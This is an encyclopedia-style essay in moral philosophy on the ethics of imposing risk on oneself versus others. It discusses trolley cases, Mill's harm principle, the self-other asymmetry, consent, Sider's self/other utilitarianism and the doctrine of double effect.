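# Harm to oneself and harm to others in choices that impose risk

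## What does it mean to risk harm to oneself or to others?

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might or might not hurt someone. Most people firmly believe that a person may take risks with his own life that he may not take with his neighbour's. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this belief, and some reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers traditionally judged acts whose results were already settled, and left decision theorists, who study rational choice, to add the probabilities afterwards. This division of labour works badly when the dispute is about who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

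### Three risks of one in a thousand

Suppose that three people each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death. A climber risks their own life by going up a loose rock face alone, for pleasure. A driver who is late for dinner risks a pedestrian's life by taking a blind corner far too fast while the pedestrian is crossing. A rescuer risks their own life by swimming out through heavy surf to a stranger who will otherwise drown.

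In many technical fields, "risk" means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. By that measure, the climber and the driver create the same risk, a thousandth of an expected death each. The rescuer does too, though he also has a good chance of saving a life. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and bad they produce, usually assess risk this way. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, counts it as a problem for utilitarians that this method treats endangering oneself for some advantage as morally the same as endangering another person for the same advantage. A utilitarian can still look for differences in the further effects, such as the fear that reckless drivers cause among pedestrians, but the expected harm itself is the same.

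The numbers alone don't show who might be harmed. The climber runs a self-regarding risk, a chance of harm that falls on the person who chooses to run it. The driver creates an other-regarding risk, a chance of harm that one person's choice creates or raises for someone else. The rescuer's risk is also self-regarding, even though he acts to help someone else, because the term refers to who might be harmed, not who might benefit.

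Exposing the pedestrian to danger is a risk imposition even if the car misses. Few people would call a risky decision good just because it turned out well. The *Risk* entry gives the example of an engineer who sends a heavy load across an unreinforced bridge with a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. But not every risk imposition counts as wrong. Common opinion, as *Risk Ethics* describes it, forbids driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running someone over and allows it at 1 in a billion, since otherwise nobody could drive at all. The driver late for dinner falls between these, but a good deal closer to the forbidden end than "one in a thousand" may suggest, because someone who drove like that twice a day would on average kill a person in under a year and a half.

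Consent also matters. A passenger who knows how the driver takes corners and gets in anyway faces a risk that the driver creates, but he has accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore distinguishes between voluntary risk-taking, risks imposed on people who accept them, and risks imposed on people who do not. But taking a dangerous job does not mean agreeing to every danger that may arise in it, and a passenger who believes the driver is sober has not agreed to ride with a drunk driver.

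None of the three wants anyone to die. The driver can foresee that he may hit the pedestrian, but he only wants his dinner, and hitting the pedestrian would not help him get it. If a bad shot fires at an enemy from so far away that the bullet has one chance in 1,000 of killing him, the probability of death is the same as in the driver's case, but most people would think the gunman worse. An agent intends a harm if it is his aim or a means to his aim, and merely foresees it if he expects it but neither wants it nor uses it. The doctrine of double effect rests on this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle is that an agent may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that he may not cause as a means to the same good.

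Doing harm also differs from allowing it. The rescuer would have allowed the stranger to drown if he had stayed on the beach, whereas a driver who runs over a pedestrian does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates this distinction from two others that people often confuse with it. The first is whether the harm is intended. A man who leaves a child to drown because he wants the inheritance intends the death but still only allows it. The second is whether the harm is certain. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed his victim if they work.

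Philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who means to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that Rachels had misunderstood the distinction, which on Quinn's view concerns how much it takes to justify an act. He argued that two acts that nothing justifies can be equally bad, even if one would have been much easier to justify. This reply seems right as far as it goes. It means that someone who drives into a pedestrian needs a far better justification than someone who fails to pull one out of the road, but that both may deserve the same contempt if they have none.

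### The switch and the footbridge

Philosophers have developed much of this vocabulary by discussing a pair of imaginary accidents. Philippa Foot started the discussion in a 1967 paper on abortion, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*. She described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. She asked why he should steer towards the one, when a judge may not frame an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob. She answered that the driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he should kill fewer, whereas the judge must choose between killing one and failing to save five.

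Thomson (1985), in an article also called *The Trolley Problem*, took the driver out of the story. In her version, the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is running towards five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman. If he does nothing he kills nobody; he lets five die. Foot's explanation would therefore tell him to leave the switch alone, and Thomson thought that he may throw it. (She gave up that view in 2008.)

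In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man leaning on the railing. The bystander can stop the trolley and save the five only by pushing the man into its path, which will kill him. Thomson reported that everyone she asked thought this impermissible.

One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths cannot explain the different verdicts. The cases differ in how the death comes about. At the switch, the rescue does not depend on the one workman. If he vanished a moment before the bystander acted, the five would still live. On the bridge, the rescue depends on the heavy man's body. Thomson gave a counterexample to the idea that the verdicts differ because it is wrong to use people. In her example, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them from behind if the one workman's body did not stop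 it. The bystander now needs him there, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

She proposed that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley because he meets two conditions. He redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, even if he lands unhurt. She called the permission to redirect a threat in this way a "distributive exemption", and conceded that it was not clear to her why there should be one.

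The trolley cases leave out something important to the comparison between the climber and the driver, though, because the person choosing is safe. The person at the switch and the person on the bridge each decide only which other people will die. Thomson came close to this point when she observed that the workman did not offer his life for the five, and that the bystander "volunteered it for him". But in neither case can the bystander volunteer his own life. Partly for this reason, Thomson later added a third track, leading to the bystander himself.

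Trolley cases also leave out chance. Lillehammer reports that Barbara Fried, a critic of the whole genre, objects that its examples have a few people choosing among a few acts whose outcomes are normally fixed in advance. Diverting the trolley is certain to kill someone on the side track, whereas the climber, the driver and the rescuer will most likely all get home unharmed.

### Mill's line

The best-known attempt to separate harm to oneself from harm to others is in *On Liberty* (1859), where the utilitarian John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to act against his will only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Others may reason with him, plead with him or criticize him for his own good, but they may not compel him. Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The principle does not cover children.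 It allows people to do things that affect others who have given free and undeceived consent, so a climber may take a willing partner up the loose rock face. Mill accepted that a person can also harm others by inaction, but he thought society should be much more cautious about compelling anyone on that ground.

The harm principle is about compulsion, by law or by the pressure of opinion. One can accept it and still deny that there is nothing morally wrong with harming oneself. A person could think the climb wrong and also think that nobody may stop it. Mill came close to saying that self-harm is never wrong, since he held that faults which hurt only the person who has them are not properly immoral. Ogien (2008), in *Self-Other Asymmetry*, goes further than Mill and reads the harm principle as the claim that harm to oneself is morally indifferent. He argues that Van Gogh's cutting off his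 own ear may have been mad but was not immoral, whereas cutting off a passer-by's ear would have been.

The obvious objection is that hardly any conduct affects only the person who engages in it. Mill himself put this forcefully, noting that nobody is entirely isolated and that a man who ruins his health or fortune hurts his dependants, can no longer do his share for others, and may lead others astray by his example. The climber may have a wife and two small children, and if he falls, other people will have to climb the same loose rock to retrieve him.

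Mill granted nearly all of this but replied that most such effects do not justify interference. A person leaves the protected sphere when he breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone, or when his conduct causes definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. A policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished just for being drunk. A man who drinks away the money his children need has wronged them, and he would have wronged them just as much by investing it soundly. Society can tolerate the remaining harm, which falls on no one in particular, for the sake of freedom.

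Mill's answer to the objection works well for the climber if he has no dependants. The mountain rescuers have agreed to their risks, and the loss of his future services to the nation is the sort of harm that Mill said society should bear. If he has two small children, the answer is less clear, because it depends on whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving them without a father is "definite" enough, and Mill gave no figure. Although the objection shows that purely self-regarding risks are rare, it does not show that the climber and the driver are in the same position, since the climber's family would suffer through what happened to him, while the car would hit the pedestrian directly. Mill had this difference in mind when he said that conduct affecting only oneself meant conduct that does so "directly, and in the first instance".

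### A case that resists sorting

In the spring of 2026, the writer Tim Urban posted a puzzle that many people argued about online for weeks. Everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. The polling firm YouGov put the puzzle to American adults in *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026).

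Someone who presses red is as safe as the bystander at the switch, while someone who presses blue endangers himself, as the climber and the rescuer do. People disagree about whether he is more like the climber or the rescuer. *Pressing the Button* (Kreuder, 2026) sets out both readings, that pressing blue is a sacrifice morality may require and that it is foolhardy.

Each side also thinks that the other is causing the deaths. Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026) reports both arguments. Red's supporters argue that nobody need be in danger, because everyone could press red, and that each person who presses blue adds to the number who might needlessly die. Blue's supporters answer that some people are bound to press blue, and that every vote for red helps to condemn them. A contributor to *Red or Blue?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, traced the quarrel to responsibility,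 writing that red's supporters keep saying "If you push blue, that's on you", while blue's supporters see themselves as taking responsibility for other people.

Both descriptions fit the rules. A vote for red makes a blue majority a little less likely, which seems to impose a risk on everyone who pressed blue. But only people who pressed blue are in danger, and those who understood the rules took that risk on themselves. Some of them would not have understood, because Urban specified that toddlers have to press a button too, alone and without help.

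## Does morality treat harm to oneself differently from harm to others?

Mill's harm principle leaves open whether the climber on the loose rock face does anything wrong. The self-other asymmetry is the claim that people may sometimes do to themselves what would be wrong to do to someone else, all else equal. Michael Stocker set out the idea in a 1976 paper, and Michael Slote developed it in a 1984 paper. In one of Stocker's examples, someone who holds his own hand in a fire for no reason is being very stupid, but someone who holds another person's hand there is doing something wicked.

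Slote's version covers benefits as well as harms. Someone who passes up a pleasure, or doesn't bother to avoid a pain, may be irrational if this affects nobody else, but on the common-sense view he isn't immoral, as he would be if he denied another person the same pleasure. Most people also think that a person may give up a large good of his own to provide a smaller one for somebody else. Lange gives a numerical example in *Other-Sacrificing Options*. If you can give a benefit of 1 to a friend or a benefit of 5 to yourself, you may choose the friend. But if you can give 1 to one friend or 5 to another who is just as dear to you, many people think you must give the 5.

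These judgements are awkward for any theory that counts everyone's good equally. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, no matter whose, then taking the 5 for yourself is as much a duty as giving the 5 to the second friend. The objection here is that utilitarianism forbids some self-sacrifice, whereas the usual complaint is that it demands too much. In an example from Lazar's *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, it even implies that a man does wrong by ordering a Chinese takeaway when he would enjoy an Indian one more.

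The asymmetry is also odd by the standards of common sense. Slote noticed that obligations usually weaken with distance, so that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. People are closest to themselves, so they should owe themselves the most, but according to common sense they owe themselves nothing directly. Slote still found the asymmetry intuitive, and admitted that he couldn't easily explain it.

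### The cinema ticket

Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, accepted the asymmetry and looked for a form of utilitarianism that could accommodate it. He first defined two choices as alike when each option in one can be matched with an option in the other that produces the same amount of good. If rightness depends only on amounts of good, matched options must be equally right or wrong. A single matched pair in which one act is wrong and the other is not therefore refutes that view.

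Sider's main examples involve two characters, Gallant and Goofus. In the first, Gallant can go to the cinema and get 5 units of pleasure, or stay at home and get none. He doesn't feel like going, and stays at home. In the second, Gallant would love to go but has no ticket. Goofus has one that only Gallant can use, and tears it up out of spite. Gallant misses out on the same 5 units in both cases, but he is at worst irrational when he stays at home, whereas Goofus acts wrongly.

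A utilitarian might reply that the cases differ in what Gallant wants, and that morality is about satisfying people's preferences, not giving them pleasure. If Gallant doesn't want to go, staying at home scores +1 and going scores −1. If he does want to go, the scores are reversed. This gives the right answer in both cases. Sider therefore changed the first case so that Gallant wants to go, has nothing to stop him, and stays at home anyway. Staying now scores −1 and going scores +1, whether Gallant or Goofus makes the decision. Gallant's choice to stay is strange, and perhaps foolish, but still not immoral. The preference theory is also wrong about the original case, since it implies that Gallant would act immorally by going to a film he didn't want to see.

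Sider thought the asymmetry would hold on any plausible measure of the good, though he called his evidence for this "meager". The evidence was that the asymmetry had survived one change of measure, and that it generally seems acceptable for a person to pass up something good for himself but unacceptable for someone else to keep it from him.

### Counting the good twice

One way to permit Gallant to stay at home is to leave out the agent's own good, so that the right act is whatever does the most good for everyone else. Sider called this selfless utilitarianism and rejected it. Suppose a man can spare a stranger an inconvenience of 1 only by undergoing a pain of 20. Under selfless utilitarianism he must undergo the pain, because only the stranger's good counts. Sider thought that he may do so, though it would be foolish, but that he certainly doesn't have to, because morality permits people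 to ignore their own good without requiring it.

Sider's solution, self/other utilitarianism, uses both sums. Let T be the total good an act produces for everyone, and O the total for everyone except the agent. An act *a* is wrong if and only if some alternative *b* has both T(*b*) > T(*a*) and O(*b*) > O(*a*). An alternative that ties with *a* on either total doesn't make *a* wrong. Since O is a sum, *b* doesn't have to be better for each of the other people, only for all of them in total.

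Suppose the man has a third option, which is to spare the stranger the inconvenience by losing only half a unit himself.

| Option | Agent | Stranger | Total (T) | Total for others (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Undergo great pain | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Take a little trouble | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If he has only the first two options, he may choose either, because doing nothing is better in total and undergoing the great pain is better for others. The third option, taking a little trouble, makes it wrong to do nothing, because it is better than doing nothing both in total and for others. But he may still undergo the great pain, and so suffer forty times as much as he needs to for the stranger's sake, because the third option is only equally good for others.

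Sider's theory handles the asymmetry neatly, but it keeps much of utilitarianism. The man must accept any loss that brings others a larger gain, so he would have to die to save two strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses the same example to explain why critics find consequentialism too demanding. Most people think they may favour themselves much more than that. They think, in an example from *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, that a person may keep his arms even though a stranger will die as a result. Sider's theory also gives others no special protection from the agent. If he can gain 5 by taking 4 from someone, he may, because the total is higher. The bystander on the footbridge, who has nothing to lose either way, must push the heavy man.

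Sider wrote about the good that would actually result from an act. The simplest way to apply his theory to risk is to use expected good instead. Suppose a death counts as −1,000,000, a day's climbing as +10 and a punctual dinner as +1. The climber's 1 in 1,000 chance of death is an expected loss of 1,000, so climbing scores −990 in total and staying at home scores 0. He may still climb if it makes no difference to anyone else. For the driver, taking the blind corner too fast scores −999 in total and −1,000 for others. Slowing down is better on both counts, so he acts wrongly if he speeds. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian were 1 in a billion, the expected harm would be 0.001, less than the value of the dinner, and he could hurry.

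If the rescuer in the surf has an even chance of saving the stranger and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, his swim is worth 500,000 to others and 499,000 in total, so on this theory he would be wrong to stay on the beach. If he were certain to die and certain to save the stranger, swimming and staying would have equal totals, and he could stay. Many people would agree that he must swim if the risk to him were small enough, though 1 in 1,000 is a lot to demand.

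Sider's theory has a more serious fault, which appears when the climb affects someone else even slightly. Suppose the climb is expected to cause mountain rescuers 0.01 units of trouble. Staying at home is now better both in total and for others, so the theory implies that the climb is wrong. As Mill conceded, hardly any risk affects only the person who takes it, so the theory implies that almost anyone who takes a risk too large for the pleasure it brings him acts immorally. A theory meant to protect people's freedom to be foolish with their own lives should not condemn their choices because of a few hundredths of a unit of inconvenience to others.

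### Rights against oneself

In *Wronging Oneself*, Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt deny that there is any asymmetry, at least in rights. They hold that each person has the same rights against himself as against anybody else. If the climber has a right that other people not expose him to a fall, he has that right against himself too. He doesn't violate it by climbing, because deciding to do something to oneself works like consent and waives the right.

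Many philosophers think that a right against oneself is absurd. The best-known argument for this is a paradox that Marcus Singer published in 1959. *What We Owe to Ourselves* (Muñoz 2019) sets it out as three premises: if A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A; if B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty; and nobody can release himself from a duty. If A and B are the same person, and he has a duty to himself, the first two premises imply that he can release himself from it, which contradicts the third. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself.

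Many defenders of duties to oneself, including followers of Kant, avoid the contradiction by denying that a person can give up the rights in question. Muñoz instead rejects the third premise. A promise to an easygoing friend binds you until she releases you, even if you know she would do so as soon as you asked. In the same way, a duty to yourself can bind you until you release yourself, which removes the contradiction. Muñoz argues that rights against oneself are useful even though you can drop the corresponding duties whenever you like, because these rights mainly serve as permissions. For example, you may keep your spare kidney because it is yours, and you may also give it away.

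Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue that proving an asymmetry requires a minimal pair, two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except that the agent acts on himself in one and on someone else in the other. Spraying lavender oil around a person with a severe lavender allergy wrongs him, and spraying it around yourself may not, but if you have no allergy, this shows only that allergies matter. Wrongs that a person can't do to himself at all, such as stealing his own property or pushing in front of himself in a queue, don't help either, because they have no self-directed case to compare. Pinching a stranger's arm violates a right and pinching your own doesn't, but the stranger hasn't agreed to it. If he had, pinching him would be as senseless as pinching yourself, but it wouldn't violate anyone's rights either.

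Sider's cinema cases don't pass this test. Gallant decides to stay at home, but he never agrees to let Goofus tear up the ticket. If he had phoned Goofus and told him to tear it up, even while wanting to see the film, Goofus would have done nothing wrong. Sider made the two cases equal in what Gallant wanted, but people often agree to things they don't want. It isn't clear that Gallant had a right to the ticket, and if he didn't, a theory about rights can't explain why it was wrong to deny it to him. But his agreement would remove the wrong whether or not he had that right.

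In a passage Lange quotes, the philosopher Douglas Portmore claims that common sense forbids sacrificing someone's greater good for another person's lesser good "even with her permission". This is hard to believe, at least for small goods. If a woman asks a friend to give her concert ticket to an acquaintance who will enjoy the concert less than she would, surely the friend may do it.

### Where consent fails

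Stocker and Slote both rejected the explanation from consent. They thought people sometimes harm themselves without anything that amounts to consent, and that in other cases consent isn't enough to make it permissible for someone else to harm them. Most of *Wronging Oneself* replies to such cases.

Nobody gives himself permission before drinking a cup of hot coffee, though pouring hot coffee into another person's mouth would normally require some sign of consent from her. If consent is only a state of mind, the drinker consents by intending to drink. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt lean towards the view that consent must be expressed, so they need another explanation of why the drinker doesn't violate his own rights. They propose that a joint decision can waive rights without any consent. Two people dancing a tango, for example, don't ask each other's permission before every turn. If A and B make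 a valid and unified decision that A will do something, then B waives any waivable right that A not do it. The same principle covers someone who acts alone, because he is always a party to his own decision.

Drunkenness can make consent invalid. Universities warn students that it is seriously wrong to have sex with someone who is drunk, even if she appears to consent, but they don't warn students against masturbating while drunk. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt reply that the warnings are about cases in which one person presses the other, may not stop when the other wants to, and leaves her with painful regrets. None of this normally happens to a person on his own. If a couple are blissfully drunk on their honeymoon, and both would stop if either wanted to, it is much less clear that either wrongs the other. This reply is fair, but it shows how hard it is to construct two cases that differ only in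 whether the act affects oneself or someone else.

Ignorance matters more for the ethics of risk. Stocker thought that causing oneself pain isn't wrong even when, out of ignorance, one has done nothing that could count as waiving a right. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt distinguish between acts that are wrong given the facts, given what the agent believes, and given his evidence. Suppose someone has just developed a lavender allergy that nobody knows about, and he or his housemate puts lavender oil in the diffuser. Either way, the act is wrong given the facts but not given anyone's beliefs or evidence, and nobody is to blame. If he had warned his housemate several times and the housemate hadn't listened, the housemate would be to blame. And if he carelessly sets off an allergy he ought to have remembered, they say, he has the same grounds for blaming himself. They call this the first straightforward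 case of wronging oneself.

The climber who knows that he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling, and falls, is in a different position. He chose to risk a fall, though not to fall, and it seems that this choice should waive his right against being exposed to the danger. If a patient dies of an operation she agreed to, knowing that it kills 1 in 1,000 patients, a careful surgeon has not wronged her, even though she never agreed to die. By the same reasoning, the climber hasn't wronged himself. He would have if he had ignored a clear warning in the guidebook about loose rock, because he would then have taken a bigger risk than the one he had accepted.

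*Accommodating Options*, another of Lazar's papers, describes a man who injures his back at the gym because he is in a hurry and lifts without proper form. Lazar thinks that the man has been really stupid but has done nothing morally wrong, so he should be angry with himself but needn't feel guilty. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's view has the strange consequence that the man wronged himself if he had simply forgotten what the trainer told him, but not if he knew he might hurt his back and decided to chance it, because then he waived his right.

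Between two people, it makes sense to distinguish asking someone before endangering him from forgetting to ask. The distinction makes less sense when there is only one person, who could complain only to himself. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt find it implausible that negligent self-harm is morally fine, and they consider their theory stronger for implying that it isn't. But the annoyance people feel after carelessly hurting themselves might be only annoyance. Lazar's verdict on this point is easier to accept.

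In some cases, even fully informed consent doesn't seem to be enough. The bioethicist Carl Elliott imagined a patient who offers his heart for transplant, knowing that he will die. Elliott thought the offer praiseworthy but thought it would be wrong for him, as the surgeon, to accept. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt answer that a surgeon can't know the donor's mind as well as the donor does, and that an offer to die is itself a reason to doubt that the donor is thinking clearly. If the surgeon could be sure that he was, they believe, the donor could authorize the operation. They see no reason why people should have authority over themselves that they can't give to others. If the heart would only relieve a stranger's mild arrhythmia, they think that consent would not be enough and the surgeon would be a murderer, but they also think that the donor would be wronging himself.

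If the surgeon's position is different because of doubts about the donor's mind, the difference should shrink as the danger does, because we don't need to be as sure that someone is willing to run a small risk as that he is willing to die. People seem to agree. A guide may take a willing client up a rock face that she would be free to climb alone, and hardly anyone objects when surgeons take a kidney from a healthy volunteer who accepts a small chance of dying. Stocker claimed that risking one's own life for a cause is easier to justify than imposing the same risk on somebody else. That is plainly true if the other person is a conscript, but much less obvious if he is a volunteer who understands the danger.

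### Owning one's interests

Lazar (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, argues that people are free to sacrifice themselves because they own their interests. Ownership entitles them to a say over how those interests are used, including whether they count for or against an act. On this view, the climber can decide that his own safety doesn't count against the climb, but the driver can't decide that about the pedestrian's safety, because it isn't his.

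Lazar had earlier argued from moral status. He thinks that people matter in a way that doesn't depend only on how much well-being is at stake. If they always had to do whatever was best with their own interests, they would be "mere sites for the realisation of value". In one of his examples, two people are walking through the desert. The larger man is more dehydrated and would benefit more from the last of the water, but he gives it to his companion. The outcome is worse than if he had drunk it himself, yet he was clearly free to give it away.

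The argument from ownership may support Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's view more than it supports the asymmetry. Owners can usually let other people use what they own. If the climber owns his interest in staying alive, he should be able to tell his guide to disregard it, and the guide would then be about as free to endanger him as he is to endanger himself. The moral difference would depend on who has the say over a risk, and a person can give someone else a say over the risks to himself.

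Another explanation, from Portmore, is that a person's own interests give him only prudential reasons, not moral ones. He adds that an act is wrong only if some alternative is better both morally and all things considered. *Accommodating Options* objects with a case in which someone finds manna that would bring him 100 units of happiness or his companion 10. If the finder's happiness has no moral weight, leaving the manna for his companion is morally better, and he may take it only because he is allowed to be selfish. If there is a further moral reason for the manna to go where it does the most good, taking it is better both morally and all things considered, so he must take it. Lazar finds neither answer believable, because it is morally best for the finder to have the manna, yet he may still give it away. Sider's theory gets this right, because taking the manna is better in total (100 against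 10) and leaving it is better for others (10 against 0).

Lazar proposes a rule that he hopes to extend to decisions under risk. Part of it is that an act is permissible if it falls short of the reasonable alternatives "only in virtue of costs borne by the agent". This handles the case of the climber and the mountain rescuers better than Sider's theory. Sider's second sum leaves out the climber's pleasure as well as the danger to him, so only the rescuers' 0.01 of trouble remains. On the most natural reading, Lazar's rule leaves out only the danger. The climber's 10 units of pleasure still count and easily outweigh the rescuers' trouble, so he may climb.

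Sider's theory lets a person give up any amount for someone else's sake, even accepting a loss of 1,000,000 to spare a stranger a loss of 1. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert argued in 2012 that permissions to sacrifice oneself do have limits. Citing them, Lazar allows that total disregard for one's own interests may be wrong, even though a minor self-inflicted harm is not. His possible examples are selling oneself into slavery and entering a particularly servile relationship, though he accepts that some people may think even these are permissible. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt reach a similar conclusion by considering consent. They discuss the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who goes along with whatever her husband wants. If she agrees only because she doesn't know that she is allowed to refuse, her agreement doesn't properly waive her rights, and both she and her husband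 wrong her.

A limit of this kind would rule out far fewer risks of harm than harms that are sure to happen. Someone who chose to die to spare a stranger a headache would be well beyond it. But a man who drives across town to fetch the stranger some aspirin also accepts some chance of dying for the sake of a headache. If death counts as −1,000,000, the headache as −1, and the drive carries a 1 in a million chance of a fatal crash, his expected loss is no greater than the stranger's gain, and most people would simply call the drive kind.

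## What does the doctrine of double effect permit?

The doctrine of double effect permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means. A man who drives across town for aspirin, for example, knows that he could die on the road, but he does not intend to die. The doctrine grew out of a question about self-defence. Augustine had thought that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas took a more lenient view in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that an act of self-defence may have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. In his view, a person's intention determines what kind of act he performs, and the defender intends only to save himself. The defender therefore does nothing unlawful, provided that he uses no more force than he needs. But he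 may not intend to kill the attacker. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may intend to kill, and only for the common good.

Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covers only a person's ultimate end, Aquinas allowed the defender to kill as a means of saving himself, which the modern doctrine forbids. Vicente Alonso defended this reading in a 1937 dissertation. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that Aquinas lets a soldier intend to kill if he does so for the common good. If "intend" referred only to ultimate ends, Aquinas would be letting the soldier kill for the sake of killing, so the word must cover means too.

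Even if Mangan is right, Aquinas may not have held the modern doctrine. According to *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, he was discussing a man who risks his attacker's life, whereas modern writers mostly discuss harm that is certain and therefore not a risk. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas forbade killing innocent people even when their deaths are only foreseen. If so, Aquinas would have rejected the doctrine's best-known modern use, defending bombing raids that kill civilians.

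Mangan credits later theologians with turning the idea into a general principle. In the early sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan seems to have been the first to apply it explicitly to killing the innocent. He used it to defend a judge who must condemn a man on the evidence in court despite privately knowing that the man is innocent. A 1647 treatise from Salamanca stated the principle in general terms in a discussion of illicit sexual pleasure, and Jean-Pierre Gury's 1850 textbook gave it its modern form.

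### Two bombers

In Mangan's version, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if he meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. He has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. In Jeff McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), the pilots differ only in what they intend. Each is fighting a just war and bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, which destroys both buildings and wins the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and he bombs the facility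 only because the explosion will be big enough to kill them.

Bombing a military target in a just war isn't wrong in itself, so both pilots seem to meet the first condition. (A strict follower of Aquinas might disagree, since on that view the terror bomber's intention already makes his a different kind of act.) Both pilots want to win the war, and neither wants the children dead as an end in itself. Mangan reads the requirement to intend the good effect as being about ultimate aims, so both pilots meet that too, though a pilot who bombed the hospital out of hatred would not.

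The important difference between the two bombers is their means. If the hospital had moved the children out the night before, the tactical bomber would be relieved and his raid would work just as well, but the terror bomber's raid would be pointless. The doctrine forbids the terror bomber's raid because he can win only through the children's deaths.

The tactical bomber still needs a good enough reason for the harm he causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he only wants to relieve the pain. In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) gives the example of a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city, which it would be wrong to bomb even if the pilot wished nobody any harm. She thinks proportionality is a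 matter of fairness, not of adding up lives, and suggests testing it by asking whether the commander would still bomb the factory if it stood next to a camp full of prisoners from his own side. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require an agent to minimize the harm, and Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept some extra danger to themselves to do so.

In the Catholic tradition, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. In a weaker, secular version of the doctrine, an intended harm can be justified, but it needs a stronger justification than a foreseen one. Neither version implies that people who foresee a death without intending it are always less guilty than people who intend one. Moschella discusses two cases. Alan burns down a building for money, knowing that someone inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill that person and does it by burning down the building.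 Uwe Steinhoff, a critic of the doctrine, sees no moral difference between them. Moschella agrees that they are equally guilty, but she doesn't think this counts against the doctrine, because callously accepting a death can be as bad as intending one.

### The man stuck in the cave

Philippa Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped behind their fattest member, who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. His head is outside, so he will survive if they wait, but rising water will drown the others unless they clear the way with a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they don't intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", but she admitted that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone is aiming at before it counts as part of the aim. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

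Jonathan Bennett made the same argument for the terror bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. If this argument is sound, hardly anyone who kills intends to kill. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) warned that such a narrow view of intended means would make the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

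One response is that it is plainly sophistry for someone who bombs people to say he intends only to make them seem dead. According to *Plans and their Accomplishment*, he surely intends to kill them, unless he thinks he is dropping knockout gas. That seems right about the bomber, but it doesn't give a rule for harder cases.

Moschella instead accepts a narrow view of intention. On her view, someone who pushes the heavy man off the footbridge needs the man's body on the track but doesn't need him dead, and so doesn't intend to kill him. Pushing him is still wrong, because it is unfair to force him to save the five. This is consistent, but it is a major concession, because many people take the footbridge case as the best evidence for the doctrine, and on Moschella's account the push is wrong for a reason unrelated to intended killing. She still says that the terror bomber aims at the children's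 deaths, though it isn't obvious why the same reasoning doesn't apply to him.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim, rather than whether he intends the harm. An agent exercises harmful direct agency if he deliberately involves someone in something because that person's involvement will serve his purpose, and the person is harmed as a result. His agency is indirect if he has no such use for the victim, or if that use isn't what causes the harm. The terror bomber needs to do something to the children, whether or not he needs them to stay dead, and the cavers need to do something to the fat man. The tactical bomber has no use for the children, and the bystander at the switch has no use for the workman on the side track. Quinn thought that direct agency is harder to justify because it treats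 the victim as available for the agent's purposes.

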